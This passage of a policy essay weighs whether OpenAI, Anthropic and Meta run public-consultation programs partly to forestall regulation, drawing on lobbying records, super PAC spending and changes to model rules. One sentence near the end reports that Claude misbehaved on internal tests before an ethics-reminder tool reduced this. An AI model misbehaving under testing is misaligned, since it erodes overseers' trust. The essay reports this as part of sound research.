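BAT was also in an unusual position because health officials wanted people to stop buying its product. The two sides therefore had little to agree on, and the company needed a way around the officials. AI companies and regulators disagree about a lot, but most regulators aren't trying to end the use of AI. This gives an AI company more room to consult people in good faith, and a better chance of persuading officials that its voluntary efforts are enough.

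The survey by Lynn and colleagues suffers least from this problem because they studied panels across the country and didn't rely on lawsuits to reveal them. They say the panels were meant to repair lost trust and credibility. The panels had some success in doing so, at least with their own members.

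## What did AI companies tell lawmakers while they consulted the public?

BAT's internal papers revealed its reasons. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent is what they have told lawmakers, in public and in a few documents that journalists obtained. These statements can show what each company wanted from lawmakers and whether it used its public consultation as an argument.

At various times, OpenAI has asked for licensing of future models, lighter rules for existing ones, relief from state laws, and mandatory national safety rules. In three detailed policy documents, two from June 2023 and one from June 2026, it did not mention its public-input programs. Anthropic has used public opinion to argue for more regulation. While running its forums, Meta has funded political groups active in state elections.

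### Licensing in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, nine days before the company launched its grant program. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he said that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" and suggested that the United States might require licenses and tests for models above a certain level of capability. He added that companies had their own responsibilities "no matter what Congress does".

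Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already said that the AI industry "doesn't have to wait for Congress" and that he hoped for voluntary action, though he also wanted legislation. A company that announced a voluntary program the following week was, among other things, doing what he had just asked for.

In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for less regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The EU's draft AI Act imposed strict duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on systems it classed as "high-risk". In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that general-purpose systems would fall into this class. In September, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with specific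 requests.

OpenAI wanted the EU to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It argued that the Act's separate requirement that companies label AI-generated content was enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a person to choose from, and permission to make urgent safety updates without a long official assessment.

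In the same paper OpenAI described its own safety measures at length, called its approach "industry-leading", and appeared to suggest that these measures should keep its systems out of the high-risk class. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that this amounted to "trust us to self-regulate". The paper is the clearest example of OpenAI offering voluntary conduct as a reason for lighter legal duties. But the conduct was safety work, and OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before it launched the grant program, so the paper doesn't show that OpenAI began consulting people in order to make this argument.

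OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and created a separate category, "foundation models", with fewer duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI influenced the result. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

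The grant program began in the middle of this dispute. On 24 May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*. OpenAI launched the program the next day. On 26 May, according to Verdict, Altman wrote that the company "of course" had no plans to leave.

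OpenAI can't have put the program together overnight to calm the reaction in Europe. The call for proposals had seven authors, set out eight policy questions and thanked more than 20 people, and OpenAI was already working with the Collective Intelligence Project on public input. OpenAI could still have timed the launch in response to the news.

Altman's positions in Washington and Brussels were compatible on paper, and someone could sincerely hold both. He asked senators to require licenses for future models more capable than any that companies had shown to be safe, while his argument in Brussels was about products OpenAI was already selling. Both positions also suited the company, since strict rules for future models would cost it nothing yet and the EU's rules could soon have been expensive.

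### What OpenAI told officials about its program

In June 2023, with the grant program open for applications, OpenAI had two good opportunities to tell American officials about it.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, had asked for comments on how to make AI companies accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), dated 12 June, 18 days after the company launched its grant program, described the reports it published on its systems' risks, the outside testers it recruited to look for failures, its automated tests and its rules for users. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future models, and suggested that governments might also license the companies that supply computing power. It did not mention the grant program or public input.

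This omission is informative because the comment was about accountability. OpenAI had written in its call for proposals that the governance of the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". If it had started the program to impress officials, this agency would have been an obvious one to tell. OpenAI may have left it out because the program had no results yet, but the company described other unfinished work in the comment, including tests for dangerous capabilities that it was still "exploring and building".

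The other opportunity came when senators sent Altman written questions after the hearing. He replied on 22 June in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). When Senator Dick Durbin asked which guardrails or regulations he supported, Altman again backed licensing and said that, before new laws took full effect, companies could make voluntary commitments on testing models before release, showing where content came from, and "trust and safety". He did not list public input, and he did not mention the grant program in any of his answers.

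Altman did cite another kind of consultation when Senator Thom Tillis asked whether OpenAI planned to give artists and writers control over the use of their work in training. He replied that website owners could already keep their pages out of some of the collections OpenAI used, and that the company was working on other ideas. He also said it was talking with "a broad variety of creators and creative groups" and would update its approach based on their feedback.

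That is close to what critics of consultation fear, because a company can offer talks when a lawmaker wants a commitment. But OpenAI was talking with a group that had a direct stake in the question rather than a sample of the public, and nothing in the answer suggests that it started the talks with Congress in mind.

OpenAI was also taking part in a second public-input program that month, on AI risks, a subject of more interest to senators than how a chatbot should describe a politician. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 demographically representative Americans spent two weeks in June 2023 giving their views on which risks and harms were most important. OpenAI had agreed to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the results. Altman could have told senators about this program, but he didn't.

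OpenAI presented its voluntary safety work to governments. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023) summarizes the company's statement for that year's AI summit in Britain. The statement covered the safety commitments OpenAI had made in July and its Preparedness Framework, a plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI issued another progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025).

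OpenAI's safety work is therefore the first place to look for a voluntary practice that the company used to influence regulation. OpenAI cited safety measures in the EU white paper, and California later built SB 53 around frameworks like the one OpenAI presented in Britain.

### SB 1047 and the request for federal preemption

Companies can support regulation in general more easily than a particular bill. In 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all took positions on one such bill, California's SB 1047. OpenAI opposed it in an August letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate the most advanced AI and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

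All three companies had consulted the public about AI by then, but they took different positions. A public-input program is therefore weak evidence about whether a company will support a law.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 also raises doubts about whether its support for licensing was sincere. The bill applied to large future models, the kind Altman had wanted licensed, and it was in some respects milder than licensing because companies would not have needed the government's permission to release a model. OpenAI could answer that it had asked Congress for licensing, not California, and that a national rule would be simpler to follow. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker when Congress is not close to passing anything.

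In March 2025 OpenAI went further in its submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It proposed that AI companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government on security would receive protection from state rules on the safety of frontier models. This combines the two meanings of "preemption", because a federal measure would override state laws in return for voluntary action by companies. The proposal is more direct evidence than anything in the history of OpenAI's consultations that the company has tried to exchange voluntary conduct for relief from binding regulation. But OpenAI offered cooperation with federal agencies in exchange, not public input.

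### From democratic inputs to "democratic AI"

OpenAI's use of the word "democratic" changed between 2023 and 2025. In its call for proposals, it defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate, and "ultimately decide on an outcome" in a transparent way.

On 7 May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, an offer to help other governments build data centers and fund start-ups. In *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, Hendrix (2025) quoted the company's promise to "spread democratic AI", which it defined as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". The company said the best way to spread it was to work closely with the US government.

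The next day Altman told a Senate committee that "we want the whole world on the US stack", meaning American technology from the chips to the applications. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.

The 2023 definition required people to take part in a decision, but under the 2025 definition a system can count as democratic because of the principles it respects and the country it comes from, even if nobody consults the public. Hendrix criticized the campaign partly because its success depended on a US government that some experts believed was itself undermining democratic principles.

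The order of events makes it less likely that OpenAI ran the grant program to earn the right to use the word "democratic". In his opening statement of 16 May 2023, before the program existed, Altman told senators that AI must develop "with democratic values in mind, and this means that US leadership is critical". This geopolitical argument did not depend on the consultations. OpenAI also didn't mention any consultation in the statements that Hendrix quotes, so the campaign isn't democratic cover in the sense of suggesting that the public has approved something. But a legislator who has heard of both the campaign and the consultations may still wrongly assume that "democratic AI" is AI that the public helped to govern.

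### The nonprofit commission

In 2025 OpenAI also consulted communities while the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in those states, were deciding whether to let it reorganize. The company began as a nonprofit, which controlled its commercial business, and it wanted to restructure that business to attract more investment.

In April OpenAI appointed a commission to hear from communities, particularly in California, and advise the company on how its nonprofit could best help them. Daniel Zingale, a former aide to California governors, convened the commission, and its members included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta. It reported in July. The attorneys general secured conditions and agreed not to object to a revised restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October and which left the nonprofit formally in control.

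The commission was more closely connected to government than the grant program was, because these officials could have gone to court to block the plan. California nonprofits had already asked their attorney general to intervene, and the commission gave OpenAI a way to talk to similar groups. Someone at the company had probably thought of this.

Even so, wanting to satisfy the attorneys general is different from the preemption motive, because they were applying existing charity law and no new binding regulation was at stake. The situation is closer to that of a chemical plant that sets up a community advisory panel when it needs a permit. The commission was asked about the nonprofit's priorities, not whether the restructuring should go ahead, so its advice could affect where charitable money went but did not address the decision under review.

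### OpenAI's positions in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI moved toward supporting stricter laws. It had backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the company dropped its support after employees expressed disappointment, and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315.

In its 3 June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on the safety of advanced models. It also wanted Congress to require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models. It said a national law should override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework was in place.

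That condition is a real change from the 2025 proposal, which would have protected companies from state rules if they cooperated voluntarily. How much the change matters depends on what counts as a comprehensive framework. The day after OpenAI published its agenda, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft House bill that a safety group said did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

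In September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourned. The company called for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which would make evaluation a condition of release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). This was much closer to Altman's 2023 position than to the company's 2025 position.

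The June agenda does mention consultation, in its section on data centers. OpenAI wrote that every site in Stargate, its data-center project, has a community plan "developed in consultation with communities", including on the site's design and energy sources. It presented this as part of being a good partner, alongside its support for laws that would require data centers to disclose their water and electricity use and pay their fair share of electricity costs.

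When OpenAI uses consultation as an argument to policymakers, it cites consultation with people who live near its data centers. This follows the example of the chemical industry's local panels, and for a similar reason, since data centers, unlike chatbots, need local permission.

OpenAI did not mention collective alignment or any other program on model behavior in the agenda. By 2026 the company had published results and changed its Model Spec in response to some of them, so the 2023 explanation that it had nothing to report yet no longer applies. Perhaps the results were not relevant enough to the agenda's main subjects, such as catastrophic risks and the safety of teenagers. The staff who run the consultations may also have little contact with those who write to legislators. Neither explanation fits well with the idea that OpenAI maintains the programs mainly as a lobbying tool.

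### OpenAI's president and the super PACs

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network in AI, started in August 2025 with $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS.

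In *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) describes its aims as light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. An earlier article, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026), contrasts this with Lehane's idea of "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws set the standard for a national law.

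OpenAI says the network does not represent it. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 June, it said that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that Brockman and his wife Anna had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Gold reported in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Lehane had earlier said OpenAI was not funding super PACs because it wanted to keep control of its political spending.

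Transformer disputes how separate OpenAI and Leading the Future are. By June 2026 the Brockmans had given the network $25 million, and Lehane had advised on setting it up. On 3 May the head of Build American AI, the network's advocacy arm, texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Both OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had provided any money.

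The messages are good evidence of how one of the network's leaders understood the arrangement, but they don't document a payment. Public filings can't show whether there was one, because Build American AI doesn't have to disclose its donors. Transformer's account of a tense meeting in May, where employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC, shows that people inside the company saw a conflict between the network's activities and what OpenAI said it stood for.

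Days after OpenAI wrote that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind anonymous fake accounts on the social network X. A company's public-input program can at least avoid this kind of deception because real people answer its questions, even if the questions are narrow and the company ignores the answers.

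The network's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. That June, OpenAI listed the RAISE Act among the laws it supported. According to Transformer, Leading the Future had also endorsed the law by then.

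The spending did not go well for either side. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats during the 2026 elections, and that most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

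The Brockmans' $25 million was 25 times the value of OpenAI's original ten grants. OpenAI thanked Brockman in its call for proposals, so he knew about the public-input program, but he used a more direct method to influence AI law. Neither he nor OpenAI depended on the consultations for political influence, though someone at OpenAI may also have hoped they would help, especially since they cost so little.

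### Anthropic

Anthropic has generally supported binding regulation. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal law. Gold reported that Anthropic was giving $20 million to a political group that campaigns for more AI regulation. The money went to a nonprofit associated with Public First, and according to Sledge, Anthropic barred its use on elections. Such a gift can still help a political network by freeing other money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First.

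Anthropic also presented its 2026 survey, in which most respondents wanted government involvement in AI, alongside its own policy proposals. This is the clearest example among the three companies of using public input to influence policy, and Anthropic used it to support more regulation.

A skeptic could reply that Anthropic stands to gain from stricter rules, like the efficient company in Denicolò's model. Using public opinion to get them would be self-interested, but it would be the opposite of regulatory preemption. Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution is harder to connect with any law. The company wrote a policy memo about it, which shows that it wanted policymakers to know about the experiment but doesn't show that it was trying to stop a bill.

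### Meta

Of the three companies, Meta comes closest to the pattern critics describe. It opposed SB 1047, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta held its forum on AI agents that November.

Meta has also paid for political campaigns directly, whereas OpenAI says it has not. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker of election filings, lists two Meta-backed groups active in state races in Texas and Illinois, which had spent $1.9 million. It also lists two larger committees, with $45 million and $20 million, that had not yet been active. The focus on states makes sense for a company worried about regulation, because states such as California, New York and Illinois were passing AI safety laws while Congress had not agreed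 on one.

According to Broxmeyer, Meta publishes its forum results partly for governments' benefit. This is much weaker evidence that Meta uses the forums to avoid regulation than citing the results in a campaign against a bill would be. Meta held the first forum before ChatGPT and the wave of AI bills that followed it, so AI regulation is unlikely to explain why the forums began, whatever Meta's reasons for continuing them.

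### Two readings of the record

OpenAI's record can support the critics' suspicion. The company asked the EU for lighter rules, opposed California's most ambitious bill and sought protection from state laws, while funding experiments in democratic decision-making and saying publicly that it wanted regulation. On this reading, the consultations made the company look open to public control while its lobbyists worked to limit that control. Leufer described a similar contradiction in the EU, where he said OpenAI boasted about its safety measures and asked politicians to regulate it, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

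The same record also supports a more charitable reading, since OpenAI would have had little reason to keep asking for regulation if it was using public consultation as a substitute. Altman called for licensing before the grant program began, and OpenAI repeated the call twice while applications were open. It described the program as a complement to regulation. By 2026 it was supporting three state laws and asking Congress for mandatory evaluations, and it had continued to consult the public throughout.

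I don't think either reading is sufficient. The charitable one leaves out SB 1047 and the 2025 proposal. The suspicious one treats the consultations as a way to avoid regulation, but OpenAI did not use them for that purpose when it addressed officials in the June 2023 and June 2026 documents.

These documents do not mention the programs, which is evidence that the programs were not an important part of OpenAI's case. Someone may still have used them in lobbying, since officials may have heard about them in private meetings or from the press.

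Both readings rely on the consultations and the lobbying happening at about the same time. That is weak evidence, because large AI companies deal with lawmakers all year. Between 16 May and 22 June 2023, OpenAI testified to the Senate, publicly criticized the EU's draft law, commented to a federal agency and answered senators' questions. Any date it chose for the launch in those weeks would have been within nine days of one of these events.

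A company that regularly deals with lawmakers can easily start a public participation program near one of those dealings by chance. If it has one notable dealing a month, evenly spaced through the year, a program that starts on a random day has about a 49% chance of starting within a week of one (12 × 15 ÷ 365, counting seven days on either side and the day itself). With two dealings a month, the chance rises to about 99%. A critic looking for a suspicious coincidence would almost always find one, even if the people running the program had never spoken to the lobbyists.

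Changes in a company's position are better evidence of its motives than single dates. OpenAI opposed a major state bill in 2024, sought protection from state laws in 2025 and endorsed several of them in 2026. It kept consulting the public through all three years, so its interest in public input did not rise and fall with its opposition to regulation. However, new AI laws remained possible throughout, so a company that consulted the public to protect itself from them would also have had reason to continue.

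## What else could explain these programs?

A company that is not trying to influence lawmakers could still have good reasons to ask the public how its chatbot should behave. It may not know what the chatbot should say about abortion or religion. It may want a product that more people like, or users who trust it more. Some of its employees may believe the public deserves a say, and its competitors may already run programs of their own. There is some evidence for each reason, but none rules out the preemption motive, because a company can have several reasons at once.

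### What employees said before the best-known programs

The best evidence from inside the companies comes from interviews with just 12 people, conducted between September 2022 and January 2023 for *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023). Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside experts. Most already had an interest in participatory or responsible AI, so they probably knew more about such work than their colleagues did.

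Even so, the interviewees had little to describe. When asked which methods they had used, many listed methods they had only heard of. They most often mentioned consulting outsiders about a product, generally specialists rather than members of the public. Participation was expensive, and its value was hard to quantify. Nobody was clearly responsible for it, and one interviewee suggested that leading such work put an employee at odds with the rest of the company. The projects that did happen gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect.

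One interviewee, who worked at a large company, recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described an attitude that the company was being fair because it had "talked to some Black people" who said a product was fine. These are the most damaging remarks in the study, and they show that someone wanted a consultation to produce a particular result. But they come from one person, who didn't say whether the preferred answer was meant for customers, managers or legislators.

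Employees also saw little reason to publicize this work. One thought that publishing the methods might give away intellectual property, and some worried about how the projects would look to outsiders. A company that consulted people purely for show would want to publicize it, so this is evidence against a simple publicity motive. The evidence is weaker for the later programs, which the companies announced themselves.

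Groves and colleagues sorted the purposes interviewees gave for participation into ten categories, including good business, building trust, accountability and democratizing AI. Avoiding regulation was not among them. Most interviewees wanted some kind of regulation that would push companies to involve the public, though one expected companies to respond by asking "how do we get out of this?" This is decent evidence that the people who do participation work are not trying to prevent laws. It is weaker evidence about executives, who may approve a budget for reasons they don't share with the staff who spend it.

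Groves and colleagues concluded that the profit motive was a barrier to participation. If companies had seen consultation as an easy way to escape regulation, they should have been more willing to pay for it. But the researchers' interviews ended four months before OpenAI announced its grants, and something must have changed to make OpenAI and Anthropic spend money on participation in 2023. Critics can point to the growing threat of regulation, but ChatGPT had also been released in November 2022, and an enormous number of people were soon asking it contentious questions. ChatGPT drew the attention of lawmakers too, so both pressures grew at about the same time, and the dates don't show which one led to the spending.

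### Uncertainty about values

A company whose AI answers contentious questions for millions of people has to choose default answers, and its engineers have no special authority to say which are right. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives many examples of such questions in a dataset drawn from OpenAI's 2025 consultation. The dataset covers 986 invented prompts and about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, some of which participants wrote themselves.

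One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The criteria participants endorsed included leaving out moral or religious commentary, explaining the relevant Islamic context, and pointing out the drawbacks for women. No model can do all three. An engineer can't run a test to decide which criteria the model should follow, and leaving out the commentary would also mean choosing one criterion over the others.

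Employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic have written about this uncertainty. In 2026, OpenAI researchers who had trained a model toward traits they considered beneficial wrote that deciding which values AI should ultimately have "requires societal deliberation and collective input". When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, which publishes what the company learns about AI's effects on society, it asked how society would help companies determine the appropriate values. Such statements are easy to make, but the problem they describe is real, and a company would face it even if no government had ever proposed an AI law.

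Uncertainty better explains the questions OpenAI and Anthropic asked people than a wish to preempt regulation does. A company mainly worried about legislation would find the public's views on safety testing or liability more useful than its views on polygyny in Senegal. Critics can answer that a company that wanted only to appear to consult the public would choose harmless questions.

### Conviction, products and trust

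Some employees think that consulting the public is right. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that it was an "obligation" for a company building technology that is supposed to solve people's problems. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project wrote in their account of the 2023 experiment that Claude's constitution showed "the outsized role we as developers play" in choosing a model's values. At OpenAI, the researcher Tyna Eloundou co-wrote the January 2024 report on the grants, worked on the 2025 consultation and co-wrote *CoVal*. People who stay with a project that long probably think it is worth doing, although they may also stay because it is their job.

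Consultation may also improve the product. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues, "It should be for good business, right?" Anthropic's experiment supports this view. It reduced bias, especially on disability and physical appearance, without lowering scores on tests of language and mathematics. A company would want that result whether or not it faced the threat of regulation.

However, a desire to improve products explains Meta's forums less well than it explains an exercise in which people rank a chatbot's answers. Companies already test products on likely users, which is cheaper than recruiting a representative sample and doesn't involve briefing people or having them question experts.

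The desire to win users' trust may explain more of what companies spend on the forums. Users who suspect that a few people in California have slanted a chatbot's answers may be reassured to learn that a cross-section of the public had a say. In its report on the 2025 consultation, OpenAI called "increasing legitimacy" a key goal. But a report that reassures users can also reassure legislators, so a company doesn't have to choose between the two audiences.

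AI companies have another reason to consult people in the history of social media companies, which made their own rules about what billions of people could post and drew criticism from every side. Meta's first forum took up one of these disputes, over climate misinformation. OpenAI seems to have had the same history in mind when it promised in the Model Spec not to optimize answers for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. It also wrote that it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company with that view has good reason to share both the decisions and the blame with other people. But this motive may include a wish to avoid new laws, because social media companies' mistakes also led to demands for regulation.

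### Imitation and shared advisers

Companies may also copy each other. "All the AI companies just look at each other," one interviewee told Groves and colleagues, who link the remark to a sociological theory that organizations facing the same conditions become more alike. Imitation would help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic started programs within months of each other, and why five more companies joined Meta's forum in 2025.

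The programs also drew on the same small group of specialists. The Collective Intelligence Project worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, and both companies thanked Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, for his help. The programs could have started around the same time because a few enthusiasts carried their methods from one company to the next, rather than because the companies shared a fear of regulation.

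### What OpenAI did with the answers

In January 2024, OpenAI formed its Collective Alignment team and planned pilots using the grant teams' prototypes. It announced a revised Model Spec in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), where it also reported pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input in future. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that the next release of the Spec would include changes based on a larger study.

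For the August study, OpenAI had a reasoning model apply the Model Spec to rank the same answers participants had ranked. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. OpenAI cautioned that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training instead of from the Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

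OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that people would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but couldn't handle nearly as many responses.

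OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and accepted only some of them. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI agreed to clarify that its models may produce political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to loosen its limits on political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support among participants, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product development.

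In both cases where OpenAI didn't adopt what participants wanted, they had asked for looser rules than the company did. Loosening the rules would have pleased some users, so these decisions don't look like an attempt to make the product as popular as possible. Concern for safety could explain them, and so could fear of how journalists and legislators would react.

OpenAI's main reason was fair. Participants had judged individual answers without having to consider what would happen if millions of people could order tailored propaganda. But OpenAI had designed the study that way. It also didn't take its final proposals back to the participants, so they had no chance to say whether the wider risks changed their minds.

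The method had also moved away from the deliberation that OpenAI asked for in 2023. In the 2025 study, participants worked through the prompts separately and, according to Hitzig and colleagues, did not see the criteria others had written. This makes the answers easier to collect and to compare with a model's behavior, but it looks more like market research than an assembly.

The work continued into 2026. In January, OpenAI released the *CoVal* dataset so that other researchers could study why people prefer one answer to another. In March, it wrote that various kinds of public feedback had led to many changes in the Spec since 2024.

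### What Anthropic kept

Anthropic put one principle from its public constitution into a product. According to *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the models Anthropic released in March 2024 were given an added instruction to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. The company credited the public experiment for the idea and said the change had reduced stereotyping. Most of the other principles had not changed since May 2023.

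One principle is not much, given that the in-house constitution in the experiment had 58 and about half of the public's ideas did not overlap with Anthropic's. Anthropic chose a principle that few people would object to and that came with a measurable improvement, as a company interested in a better product would. Still, a company that wanted only publicity could have published the research paper and done nothing more.

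This makes one of Gilad Abiri's criticisms too sweeping. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, he writes that Anthropic's research arm showed that democratic input works and "the company's product arm ignored the evidence". The product arm did use a little of that input in 2024. The two arms also overlap. Amanda Askell, a lead author of the constitution Anthropic published in 2026, helped train and evaluate the experimental models, and Jared Kaplan, another of its authors, advised on the project.

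So at least two of the people behind the 2026 constitution knew about the experiment, yet the document doesn't mention it. They may have thought the results didn't suit the new format. The 2023 constitution was a list of principles, while the 2026 one explains at length why Claude should behave in certain ways, and short statements that people can vote on are hard to fit into a long argument. That would explain why Anthropic didn't reuse the statements, but not why it didn't ask the public about the new document.

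Anthropic has instead held talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it describes in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026). It hopes the talks "might inform" the constitution. The company consulted experts rather than a sample of the public, a substitution that some interviewees also described to Groves and colleagues.

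The talks have already produced something Anthropic can use. In one session, scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests, although researchers don't yet know whether the reminder itself or just the pause made the difference. A company would want more conversations like this for the ideas they produce, even though those ideas seem unlikely to help it head off a law.

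### Meta's forums

Meta's follow-through is harder to assess. The company says the forums "inform" its products and policies, which could mean anything from rewriting a rule to having a product manager read a summary. Unlike OpenAI's report on its consultation, Meta's claim doesn't distinguish the ideas the company adopted from those it rejected.

However, Meta has held at least one forum each year from 2022 to 2025, in different countries and on different subjects, and persuaded other companies to join the latest. A company that wanted a single burst of good publicity could have stopped after the first. Meta's continued use of the forums suggests that somebody there finds them useful, but it doesn't show what they are useful for.

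### Why outsiders take part

The nonprofits and researchers who help run these programs have their own reasons for taking part. In the Anthropic experiment, two people from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, led the work with two from the company. The nonprofit alone decided which statements to remove, using criteria both sides had agreed on. The organizers wrote afterward that they weren't sure they could have trained the models without working closely with the method's inventors. A nonprofit that wants the public to shape a leading AI model therefore has few options besides working with the companies that make such models.

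According to OpenAI's summary, many of the teams it funded found that participants became more hopeful about the public's ability to guide AI. In the Collective Dialogues project, 85% of participants on average supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be updated regularly as problems emerge and understanding improves. A one-off grant can't meet that request for continuing work.

OpenAI also published results that were less comfortable for the company. Two teams, Deliberation at Scale and Recursive Public, found that people were wary of how much power democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers. The grantees had some reason to be polite because they had taken OpenAI's money, but neither they nor advisers such as Landemore had to believe that a company should keep control.

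### Different motives in one company

People in different jobs can support the same program for different reasons. At an OpenAI forum event, a speaker presenting the Collective Alignment team's work repeated TIME's description of computer scientists at the company trying to align AI with human values while strategy and policy staff asked whose values those should be and who should decide.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment had a similar mixture. The company filed its account of the work under both "Policy" and "Societal Impacts", gave its policy team's email address for questions and attached a memo for policymakers. The account also covers technical problems, such as how to stop a model from apologizing when someone types "hey". The memo and the technical work together suggest that the people involved cared about both lobbying and the model.

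OpenAI's process for revising the Model Spec also mixes these interests. Researchers and product staff comment on the document, as do people from the policy, legal, communications and global affairs teams. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate", which means keeping the acceptance of the public and the authorities. A researcher may support a change because participants wanted it, a product manager because users will like it, and someone in global affairs because it won't upset a government.

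Companies can also use research results in ways the researchers may not have planned. In March 2026 Anthropic published what nearly 81,000 Claude users had told it about their hopes and fears for AI. On Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team that does such research says it turns its findings into changes to Claude and new tests. But the study also appears in the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), where the company's president, Daniela Amodei, cites users' stories to show that AI is already improving lives. One is about a lawyer in India who had feared Shakespeare's prose and began reading *Hamlet*.

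When several teams support a program, it may be impossible to say which motive explains it. Suppose a program costs $1 million a year, and a company will keep it only if it is worth at least that much. The research team values it at $600,000, the product team at $300,000, and the policy team, which thinks it may soften a bill, at $200,000. The total is $1.1 million, so the company keeps the program. Helping to avoid regulation accounts for less than a fifth of that value. Yet if the bill failed and the policy team lost interest, the total would fall to $900,000 and the company would close the program, even if the people running it had never considered the bill.

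## What evidence would tell the motives apart?

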